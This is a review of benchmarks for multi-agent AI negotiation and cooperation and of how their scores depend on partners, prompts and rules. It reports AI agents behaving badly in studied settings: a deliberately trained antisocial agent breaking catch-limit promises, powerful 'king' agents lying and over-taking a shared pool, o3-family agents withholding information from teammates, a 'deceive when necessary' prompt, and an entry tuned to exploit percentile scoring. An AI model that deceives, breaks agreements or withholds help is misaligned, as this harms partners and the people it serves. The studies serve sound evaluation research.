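A median result gives a game rating of 2000, and each percentile point above or below the median adds or subtracts 80. After every game, the agent's rating moves part of the way towards the game rating. If it moved 1% of the way, a result at the 90th percentile, which gives a game rating of 5200, would raise an agent from 2000 to 2032. The leaderboard also multiplies an agent's total gain or loss since its starting rating by g/(g + 30), where *g* is the number of games it has played, so an agent with 30 games gets half of its gain or loss.

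Each update starts from the current rating, so the order of the games affects the rating, as it does in chess. For this reason, another entrant's paper, *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026), uses the percentile from each game in its experiments instead of the leaderboard rating.

How much an extra point of payoff raises a rating depends on how past payoffs are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, improving from 50 to 51 gains one percentile point, or 80 points of game rating. Now suppose that 80% of past payoffs are exactly 50, 10% are below 50, and 10% are above 51. A payoff of 50 is then at the 50th percentile, because the program counts half of the ties as beaten, and a payoff of 51 is at the 90th. The same improvement now gains 40 percentile points, or 3,200 points of game rating.

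This can reward reckless bargaining. Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 or hold out for 51, with a 40% chance that the talks fail and it gets nothing. Holding out lowers its average payoff from 50 to 30.6. But with the 80% pool, it raises the agent's average percentile from 50 to at least 54, because the agent lands at the 90th percentile 60% of the time. Leaving aside the adjustment for opponents, the agent would move up the table despite earning almost two fifths less.

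When most past games failed, a poor deal can earn a high rating. Suppose 70% of past games ended with one side walking away and a payoff of zero, while the rest had payoffs of at least 10. An agent that accepts 5 out of 100 is then at the 70th percentile, for a game rating of 3600. If past payoffs had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same deal would have been at the 5th percentile, with a rating of −1600.

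### A program built to beat the pool

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a GLEE entry that follows fixed rules, writes its messages from templates, and makes no calls to a language model during play. Srivastava and Aqlan started from 77,467 earlier games that the benchmark's creators had published. In those games, payoffs clustered around even splits and fair prices, much as in the 80% example.

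In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pot that loses value to each of them with every round. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a player keeps after a round's delay. If there is no fixed last round, game theory gives the proposer this share of the pot:

(1 − δ_other) / (1 − δ_own × δ_other)

The equilibrium share is what a proposer would get if both players were perfectly rational and selfish, in which case they would agree at once. A proposer whose payoff keeps 90% of its value each round, facing an opponent whose payoff keeps 95%, should get 0.05 / 0.145, or about 34%. With the positions reversed, it should get 69%. But the actual opponents often accept an even split even when they could in theory hold out for more, so a proposer that asks for only 34% gives money away. An early version of the agent made this kind of mistake.

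The final version's highest demand is the largest of three numbers: the equilibrium share (limited to 70% of the pot), a target drawn from past results, and 52%. The demand is then capped at 80%. The target starts at the payoff that beat 90% of past results and falls as the rounds go by. If the equilibrium share is 34% and the target is 60%, the agent asks for up to 60%. Similar limits, also based partly on past results, determine which offers it accepts.

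To measure how much this fitting to the pool helped, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of their bargaining games against each of three frozen snapshots of the opponents.

| Change to the agent | Change in average game rating |
|---|---|
| Without the fitting to the pool | −274 to −330 |
| Even splits only | −1,074 to −1,136 |
| Equilibrium play only | −1,994 to −2,007 |

At 80 points per percentile, the fitting added about 3.4 to 4.1 percentile points per game, and equilibrium play alone lost about 25. The larger figure is uncertain because the equilibrium version also lacked other safeguards, and about a third of its replays ended without a deal, often because of how a statistical model expected opponents to respond. In replays where the records fixed every response, equilibrium play still lost 418 to 678 points. The replay method may also exaggerate losses, since one change that lowered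 scores by about 188 points in live games lowered them by roughly twice as much in the replays.

GLEE Competition (2026) ranks each account by its best agent. One account came 26th of 71 because a copy of its main agent was rated 2098. The main agent played 117,280 games and finished with an overall rating of 2056. If a rating reflects the average game, 2098 means an average percentile of about 51.2, so the copy placed in the upper half of the table while doing only slightly better than the median result. Three copies that ended on the same rules had bargaining ratings of 1987, 2168 and 2231, so a difference of a few places in the table may not mean much.

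Srivastava and Aqlan got their best results in persuasion, which they attribute to how their opponents behaved. Sellers in the live pool often lied about quality and buyers trusted too little, so an agent that was honest most of the time stood out. In the earlier public games, recommendations were mostly truthful. The change illustrates a risk the researchers acknowledge, that targets fitted to a pool go out of date when the pool changes.

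The agent's knowledge of what people usually accept came mostly from the researchers' statistics. Its rank is therefore stronger evidence that the researchers understood the pool than that the agent could work out what an unfamiliar opponent wants. The percentile score is still defensible, because knowing what people usually accept is a large part of bargaining. The equilibrium agent's failure is also real, since it often got no deal at all.

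### Do ratings change with the opponents?

The best evidence that ratings can be fairly robust comes from SocialGym, where raw win rates depend heavily on the opposition. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, it won 89% of games against other models but only 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers. A rating is supposed to correct for this by giving more credit for beating strong opponents.

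He and colleagues tested whether it does. They sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups and compared its actual share of wins with the share the ratings predicted. In 21 of 25 cases, the two were within 2 percentage points of each other. They also recalculated each model's rating using only its results against the top three, middle four or bottom three models. This changed the rating by 8 points on average, which alters a predicted win rate by about one percentage point. They conclude that a model's rating depends little on which opponents it meets.

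This is good evidence for the overall ratings, which combine 18 games and about 3,700 comparisons per model, because it shows that a model's rating didn't come mainly from beating the weakest entrants. However, all ten models came from three families (GPT, Gemma and Qwen) and none was among the strongest of 2026, so a new model with a different style could still change the order. The result also doesn't apply to single games, where Qwen3-1.7B could come first by searching everyone's bags.

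The test could also miss a cycle. In the example with A, B and C, each agent has two opponents of similar strength and wins 60% of its games against one and 40% against the other. Its combined record is 50%, as the ratings predict, so the agent would pass the test. A table of the win rate for each pair would reveal any large cycle, and ten models form only 45 pairs.

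## How much does a score depend on the partners at the table?

Ratings like SocialGym's correct for each opponent's strength, but payoffs and survival rates don't. When five agents share a lake, each one's catch depends on what the other four leave, so any agent's score partly reflects how its partners behave.

### What a group of copies can show

In self-play, the same agent fills every seat, so there are no partners to choose. This is easy to set up, and the standard GovSim runs use it. But the result measures how a group of copies performs, and copies share habits that other agents may not have.

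Suppose two agents must meet at one of two pubs without talking beforehand. Agent A always picks the first pub on the list and agent B always picks the last. Two copies of A always meet, and so do two copies of B, so both agents score 100% in self-play. When A is paired with B, they fail every time, which isn't visible in either self-play score.

Shared habits can also hinder copies of the same model, as in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, where all the agents reacted alike.

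Self-play covers very few of the groups that an agent might join. If ten agents are available for five interchangeable seats, there are 2,002 possible groups, and only ten consist entirely of copies of a single agent. Those ten are the right ones to test if a company plans to run identical agents that deal only with one another, but the results are much less useful for predicting how an agent will bargain with other companies' agents.

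### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, was designed to measure how well agents cooperate with partners they have never met. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so teams could change only the code around it, such as the memory and prompts.

Smith and colleagues separate the rules of a scene from the population of players in it, so that they can change one and keep the other. Each scene comes in two forms. In a resident run, copies of the tested agent fill most of the seats, and background players written by the organisers fill the few that remain. In a visitor run, the background players are in the majority. They follow recognisable human patterns, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others do.

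A resident run with an uncooperative background player tests whether the majority can keep cooperating, while a visitor run among cooperative players tests whether a newcomer can work out the local customs and follow them.

There were five settings:

| Setting | What the players have to do | Skills the organisers expected to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Play short games of trust and risk, with talks in between | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions, calculation |
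| Pubs | Choose the same pub as friends with other tastes, when some pubs may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Agree on prices for fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour dispute | Decide each day whether to strike or work | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State formation | Ally two villages against raiders and keep their own villagers on board | Negotiation, persuasion |

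Teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then ran the final tests on 14 held-out scenarios, with different times, places, numbers of players and background players.

In principle, the score is the share of all players in a run who play jointly cooperative strategies. If four background players cooperate in a visitor run and the visitor doesn't, the share is still 80%, so the figure means little without a comparison agent in the same seat. In the contest itself, a language model awarded points to each agent based on how the scene turned out. The organisers designed most scenes so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone, so they treated an agent's own points as a measure of cooperation.

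The average agent got less than half of the possible score in most scenarios, more than half in several, and close to 90% in one. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour (recognising uncooperative acts and responding with a suitable penalty). The best agents differed from the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent", mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

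These findings about skills are less certain than they look. Persuasion is listed for every setting except haggling, coordination only for the pubs, and following conventions only for the reality show. With so few settings, it is hard to tell whether agents lacked a skill or the setting was difficult for some other reason.

After this first stage, the five best entries and the baseline played one another. As with other Elo ratings, only differences within a column are meaningful.

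| Agent | First stage: rating (place of 26) | Cross-play: rating (place of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| CGCal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| FluffyAgent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Loss Aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Super Agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

MegaMind led the first stage but came last in the second, which was cross-play. Some reshuffling was likely, since only 26 points separated the top five in the first stage, which predicts a win rate of about 54% for first against fifth. MegaMind's fall below the baseline agent is more surprising. Its 111-point lead over the baseline in the first stage predicts that it would win about 65% of their encounters, while its 26-point deficit in cross-play predicts 46%. However, its last place depends on the rating method. Smith and colleagues also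 ranked the six agents with three voting methods, and MegaMind came fourth in all three, above the baseline. The top three were the same under every method.

MegaMind picked one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, whereas CGCal looked for common ground while considering its own expected profit. A single contest can't establish that countering works on simple background players but fails against capable ones.

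Two other entries tried to detect whether they were playing with copies of themselves. "Secret AIgent" used this to cooperate with its copies, and "Sherlock" switched strategy depending on whether it classified the run as resident or visitor. They finished 20th and 23rd in the first stage, so detecting copies didn't help much on Gemma 2. A stronger model might detect them better, and could then score well in resident runs without being more cooperative towards strangers.

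Smith and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, so the low scores may reflect overfitting (tuning an agent too closely to the examples at hand) rather than the limits of what language models can do. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The 14 scenarios are all text-based and cover a small part of social life. A further limit is that every entrant in the cross-play used the same model, so unfamiliar partners had different instructions but used language and reasoned in much the same way.

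### Changing one member

A more direct way to measure partners' influence is to keep a group the same and replace one member. Piatti and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 with their greedy newcomer. The survival rate fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, a difference that could easily be luck. The fall in equality is stronger evidence that the newcomer changed the outcome, and its late arrival explains little of that fall. If everyone had taken 10 tons a month and the newcomer had only missed the first three months, equality would have been about 96%, but it was 71.7%.

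A newer experiment changed an agent's training instead of its instructions. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The texts mostly showed people using it to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit others in the antisocial set. For comparison, they trained a third version on texts about AI systems that misbehave. They then put the resulting agents in GovSim's fishing game, either as a group of five copies or as a single agent alongside four reference agents built on the original model.

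| Agent | Five copies: groups that lasted 12 months | One among four reference agents: groups that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 of 5 | – |
| Prosocial | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trained on texts about misbehaving AI | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The prosocial agent would look mediocre in self-play and excellent as a visitor. A benchmark that averaged the two kinds of run could give it any survival rate from 40% to 93%, depending on how many of each it included. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The agent may have done better as a visitor because it followed the reference agents' lead, though this is a guess. Its catches closely tracked theirs, and it had no such lead to follow among its own copies.

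Self-play also does not reveal a difference between the last two agents in the table. Both fail every time when playing with copies of themselves, but one left a third of its mixed groups intact.

The antisocial agent did most of its damage early. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each reference agent took 10. In one run it took 30 tons that month, after which 30 tons remained in the lake and regrew to 60. The agent then agreed to a limit of 10 tons, took 12 in each of the next two months while making excuses, and finished by taking 15 of the last 30 tons. The agreed limit was already too high, because a lake of 60 tons can sustain only 6 tons per agent. The others must have cut their catches well below 10 tons, or the lake would have been empty sooner, so their restraint left more for the antisocial agent to take. Kumar and colleagues found that this behaviour was typical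 of the agent, which broke its promises with its next catch 82% of the time.

These results come from models that the researchers deliberately altered, so they do not show how often such agents occur in practice. The reference group's perfect record rests on only five runs. In a repeat with OLMo, another open model, even the unaltered group collapsed about half the time, which left less cooperation for an altered agent to ruin. With Qwen, one altered agent was enough to damage cooperation, but nobody tested groups with two, three or four, so it is unclear whether the damage rises steadily with their number.

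### When one seat has more power

An agent's partners also include whoever the rules put in charge. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes SovSim, a simulation in which the same model plays all four agents, but one agent can do more than the others. The agents share a pool that starts at $120, doubles each round up to that amount, and collapses if they leave less than $12. An agent can normally take up to $30 per round. It receives a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking $3 pays the taker $1 but costs every agent, including the taker, 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents that round while the group loses $2.

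The simulation has three unequal versions. In the first, a boss has the same $30 limit as the others but moves last and sees what they took. In the second, a king also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the third, the king also tells the others how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie about it.

| Model in all four seats | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
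|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Across all eleven models in the study, it was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

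When all agents have equal power, five of the six models in the table have a perfect score and look equally safe. Their scores diverge when one agent gets first claim on the leftovers, even though the model and the pool stay the same. GPT-5's groups always survived under a boss but never under a king. The share of the leftovers that the leader took accounts for about three quarters of the variation in survival time between models (R² = 0.75). This relationship is partly built into the game, because a king who takes most of the pool ends it.

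Five runs are few, and some were nearly identical. The study had the models give their most likely answer at each step, and all five of Llama's groups with a truthful king collapsed after two rounds with the same total payoff. The agents also couldn't talk, so subjects had no way to object to a greedy king. Because the same model played every role, the study can't show how a model behaves under a king played by a different model.

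### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Prices also depend on who the agent is trading with. In December 2025 Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees, in which Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an AI interviewer first asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the version where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

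Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know which model they had.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

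The price an Opus seller got also depended on the buyer's model, averaging $24.18 when the buyer used Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer used Opus. These averages may cover different items, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a test in which every agent used Opus would have missed Opus's advantage over a weaker agent, because whatever one copy gained on price, another copy would have lost.

The employees who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, which is not a statistically significant difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily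 be due to chance.

The survey was too small to show that people were equally satisfied. From the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.7 points, which is consistent with a noticeable preference for Opus. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading with colleagues for modest sums, and people might look harder at the price if they were selling something as valuable as a house.

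Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to use satisfaction as the main score for a negotiating agent. Someone who hoped to get $30 for a bike and got $38 has good reason to be pleased, unless they learn that another agent could have got $65. Satisfaction depends on what the person expected, and surplus is measured against what they would have accepted, so neither shows the best price on offer. Anthropic could estimate the price difference only because it ran the same market several times with different agents.

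An average fairness rating can also hide unfair deals. On a scale where 4 is fair, the average could be 4 even if half of the deals were grossly unfair to one side and half to the other. A study should therefore report how far individual ratings lie from 4, as well as their average.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because price doesn't reflect everything people care about. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned, a poor purchase at any price. People may also care how their agent treats their colleagues. One participant asked for an agent that wouldn't haggle much, and a price-based score would penalise an agent for doing as he asked.

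### What a partner report should state

A score from a group should come with a short description of who was in the group, in what proportion, and whether they had been seen before. The description should include each agent's model, instructions and any special powers, since a king and a peasant built on the same model are very different partners. The proportion matters because survival rates were very different when one prosocial agent joined four others and when all five agents were prosocial.

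"Seen before" can mean that an agent remembers its partners from earlier games, or that its developers tested it against them. Both can raise a score, but the agent itself has learned about its partners only in the first case. It also helps to know whether partners that seem new run on the same model as the tested agent, as they all did in the Concordia contest.

| Test | Who sat at the table | Seats held by the tested agent | Seen before? |
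|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim, standard runs | Copies | All 5 | Copies of itself |
| Concordia, resident runs | Copies and background players | A majority | Background players held out |
| Concordia, visitor runs | Background players | A minority | Background players held out |
| Replacement study | Four agents on the original Qwen3-32B | 1 of 5 | No shared games, but the same original model |
| SovSim | Copies, one with more power in three of the four versions | All 4 | Copies of itself |
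| Project Deal, mixed runs | Agents on Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, assigned at random | 1 of 69 per person | No earlier market, but the same developer |

Results for different groups should also be reported separately. For the prosocial agent, that means reporting 6 of 15 among its own copies and 14 of 15 as the only newcomer among four reference agents, rather than a combined 20 of 30.

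## Did negotiation produce the score?

Describing the partners doesn't show how much the agents' messages contributed to the score. A group may keep its lake full or find a deal that everybody accepts after a long exchange of messages, but the messages may not be the reason. One agent could have worked out the answer alone, the rules could have made it obvious, or a sentence in the prompt could have been mostly responsible. Researchers test these explanations by changing one part of the setup and running the test again.

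### Removing the talk

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim without its monthly discussions, using the four models that had kept the resource going in more than 10% of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Overuse rose by 21% according to the paper's introduction and by 22% according to its results section. It isn't clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. The four models' overuse averaged about 24% with discussion, so without it the average would be about 29% if the increase is relative and about 46% if it is in percentage points.

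On either interpretation, discussion reduced overuse among these four models. The test provides little evidence about the other eleven, because most of them ran out of fish, grass or clean water within two months, before they had talked much.

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' messages, and it classed 54% as negotiation and 45% as information. These shares don't show what the messages contributed, because a message such as "let's each take 10 tons" both proposes a deal and passes on the result of a calculation. An agent that can't work out the sustainable limit may need only the number. The universalization prompt gave every agent that number and helped groups last longer, so spreading it may be a large part of what discussion does. One could test this by replacing the discussion with a notice that states the limit and checking whether overuse stays low.

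O'Neill and colleagues barred only one player from negotiating. In their conquest game, each of four players secretly needs two particular regions, and the first to control both wins. Agents drawn from a pool of six models won 22.2% of games over 162 starting positions. When the tested agent could neither start a negotiation nor be invited to one, it won 12.3% (p = 0.013). Being left out is a handicap when the other three players can still form alliances. The result doesn't show that talk improves play in general, because each game has at most one winner, and the four players would be competing for the same number of wins if nobody could talk.

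### Removing the other parties

In the six-party game, a program casts the other parties' votes, so the proposer can play alone. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. They gave the proposer the public description of the game, its own points and the opening deal. It then named a final deal after either one or six rounds of reasoning.

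| Model | Setup | Five-way agreement | Six-way agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Six agents | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | One agent, six rounds | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | One agent, one round | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Six agents | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One agent, either version | Always | Never |

The lone agent does well because the public description reveals much of what the other parties want. It mentions an Environmental League that fears for the local dolphins and sea lions, and other cities that want compensation for lost tourism. From this, the agent can guess that the League will reject permanent ecological damage and that the cities might accept $300 million when the options range from nothing to $600 million.

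García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark fails to measure communication and negotiation. This criticism is fair for the five-way rate but too strong for the game as a whole. They ran ten games per condition, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Qwen's six-agent groups also satisfied all six parties in three games out of ten, which Qwen alone never did. Its solo runs all gave the same answer, so they amount to a single attempt, and the difference could be luck. But getting the sixth party's consent is the hardest part of the game, and the part where talk would be most likely to help.

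A test of this kind can show only that a score is possible without talk; six agents may still reach the same score by using what they tell each other. A better test would hide the clues, for instance by renaming the Environmental League "party C" and the ecological options "1, 2 and 3". If the lone agent then did no better than chance (about 11% by this team's count of passing deals) while six agents kept their score, the talk would have to be responsible. García and colleagues recommend changing the game so that agents cast their own votes and a lone agent can't compete.

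They also argue that a group has nothing left to gain once it finds a passing deal. By their count, 62 of the 77 passing deals in the basic game allow no Pareto improvement. (Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55 passing deals; García and colleagues say they corrected an error in the original analysis code.) Yet the average payoff per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points among the passing deals, so better bargaining could raise the total considerably without changing the agreement rate.

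A low score, like a high one, can have little to do with negotiation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in this replication, produced no readable result in six of its ten games, in some cases because it put the wrong markers around its answer. Its published five-way rate of 30% seems to count all ten games, which would mean three successes in the four readable ones. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 44% fits four successes in nine games, with its one failed game left out. The two rates therefore appear to use different denominators. On readable games alone, the smaller model would be ahead, though four games are very little evidence. Reporting unreadable runs separately from failed negotiations would avoid this confusion.

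Talk should matter more when one agent has information that another needs and can't guess. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams with separate roles, compares the full team's score with a single agent's score on the same tasks. The team tended to do better when the written specification contained decision rules that the agent doing the work couldn't derive from its own files. In other categories, such as incident response, the single agent did better. Some categories contain only three tasks, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

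### Giving one agent everyone's interests

When a group does badly, the task may be too hard for the model. One way to check is to give a single agent all the parties' requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

In each scenario, several people want something from a shared resource that can't satisfy them all. A coordinator is one agent that serves everybody. In a team, each person has a separate agent, and the agents either can or can't send each other messages. There are four environments:

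- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers want jobs done overnight. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.
- **Software release.** Four programmers each want a fix included before a deadline, but there isn't time to test every fix.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. The score counts patients who get an appointment in time, provided that the agents also rebook whoever loses a slot.
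- **Personal assistants.** A group orders food or books a trip together, and one member has a special request. The score is how often the final order honours it.

Teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. In the computing budget environment, Claude Opus 5 reached 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30% as a team with messages and 7% as a team without. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 32%, 12% and 2%. In the software release environment, teams with messages reached 81% (Opus) and 78% (Sonnet), compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. The coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as teams with messages.

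The budget results suggest that messages helped a great deal but recovered less than half of what the group lost by having separate agents. In the clinic, however, messages seemed to hurt performance. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients without messages and 69.5% with them. Agents in the "silent" teams could still communicate, because they could read and write shared patient notes and see the same calendar.

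The coordinator's score shows that the model can do much better when one agent knows and decides everything. It doesn't show that conflicting interests caused the team's losses, because separate agents also have separate information, their messages arrive late, and nobody is in charge. Paliskara and colleagues therefore tried to repair each problem in turn.

With the computing budget, the trouble was partly that many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. The researchers then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this leader, Claude teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

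In 94% to 99% of completed cases in the personal-assistant environment, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent ordered, the request was in its context (the text the model can see) in only 47% to 67% of cases. Often the agent had not received its messages yet, which has little to do with bargaining skill.

To test this, Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a new rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request. When the researchers repeated the failed runs without changing anything, 45.5% did, because a run that failed by chance will often succeed the second time. The rule therefore accounted for about 28 percentage points of the improvement.

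In the clinic, three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the coordinator achieved without them. The instructions told agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives such as a waiting list, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The coordinator's score is therefore not an upper limit for teams, but the result doesn't show that teams are better, since the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

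### Unable or unwilling?

An agent that doesn't help its group may be unable to or may choose not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game to distinguish the two, in which helping is free:

1. Ten copies of a model start with different pieces of information, 100 in all.
2. Each agent always has two tasks. A task needs four particular pieces, and the agent earns money by submitting it once it has all four. A new task then replaces it.
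3. A public list shows who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost.
4. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own earnings.

An agent that requests everything it needs in one round can submit both tasks in the next, so ten agents should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits at the first opportunity averaged 204, which counts as 100%.

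The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In the first version, a program requests every missing piece from everyone who has it, so the result depends on whether the agents send it. In the second, a program truthfully answers every request, so the result depends on whether the agents ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
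|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both do badly in the ordinary game, but for different reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shares readily but is poor at asking and submitting. o3 has the opposite problem. Its agents nearly match the perfect program when help is guaranteed, but their performance collapses when they depend on one another's willingness to send. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information even though they understand the task. The agents' private notes included explicit reasoning about withholding, though the researchers acknowledge that such notes can be rationalisations. A small bonus for sharing also improved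 the performance of the models that cooperated least.

The case against o3-mini is weaker than the table suggests. If the program had only saved the agents the work of making requests, o3-mini's score should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. In the ordinary game, its agents truthfully answered 94.6% of the requests they received. They evidently shared readily when another agent asked, and less readily when a program asked on that agent's behalf. Perhaps there were too many requests, or the agents shared less without the usual back-and-forth. Whatever the reason, automating the requests changed the agents' situation as well as isolating one skill.

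In the ordinary game, o3 submitted only 44.6% of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces, and withholding by others doesn't directly explain that. The result with automated replies still shows that o3 can ask and submit, but its low score in the ordinary game probably has more than one cause. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and each condition had five runs.

### How far do the prompt and the rules move the score?

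O'Neill and colleagues also gave their agents three new prompts, one at a time, while the opponents kept the old one. Telling an agent either to bargain harder or to seek more military support from opponents raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. On a smaller set of positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of games and the average agent won 22.0%. The best prompt therefore raised the win rate almost half as much as switching from an average model to one of the strongest in the pool would.

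These gains are less certain than they look. The p-values are 0.024, 0.041 and 0.017, but the simplest correction for trying three prompts triples them to 0.072, 0.123 and 0.051, all above the usual limit of 0.05. The prompts did change how the agents negotiated, though. With the prompt to bargain harder, the share of deals that the agent accepted without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, while the agent closed about as many deals as before, so better bargaining is a plausible cause of the extra wins. The advantage would presumably shrink if the opponents had the same prompt.

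Changing the rules can have a much larger effect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put six agents through four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, and then tried different additions to the rules:

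- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator:** players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contract:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

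In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Rules | Average of the six agents | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | 9% | 32% |
| Reputation | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Repetition | 59% | 65% | 54% |
| Mediator | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| Contract | 80% | 114% | 78% |

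The models are the same in every row, so the scores did not change because the models became better at negotiating. The ranking of the agents also changes, with Gemini last of the six under both reputation rules and first under contracts, where payments from other players raised its score above 100%.

The scores depend on more than the rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation under any of these additions, so the differences between rows partly reflect how well the models handle each one. With mediators and contracts, the agents also have to write proposals and vote on them, which is a kind of negotiation. The researchers also point out that every agent's payoff depends on the other five. They repeated each pairing only three times and rely on the averages.

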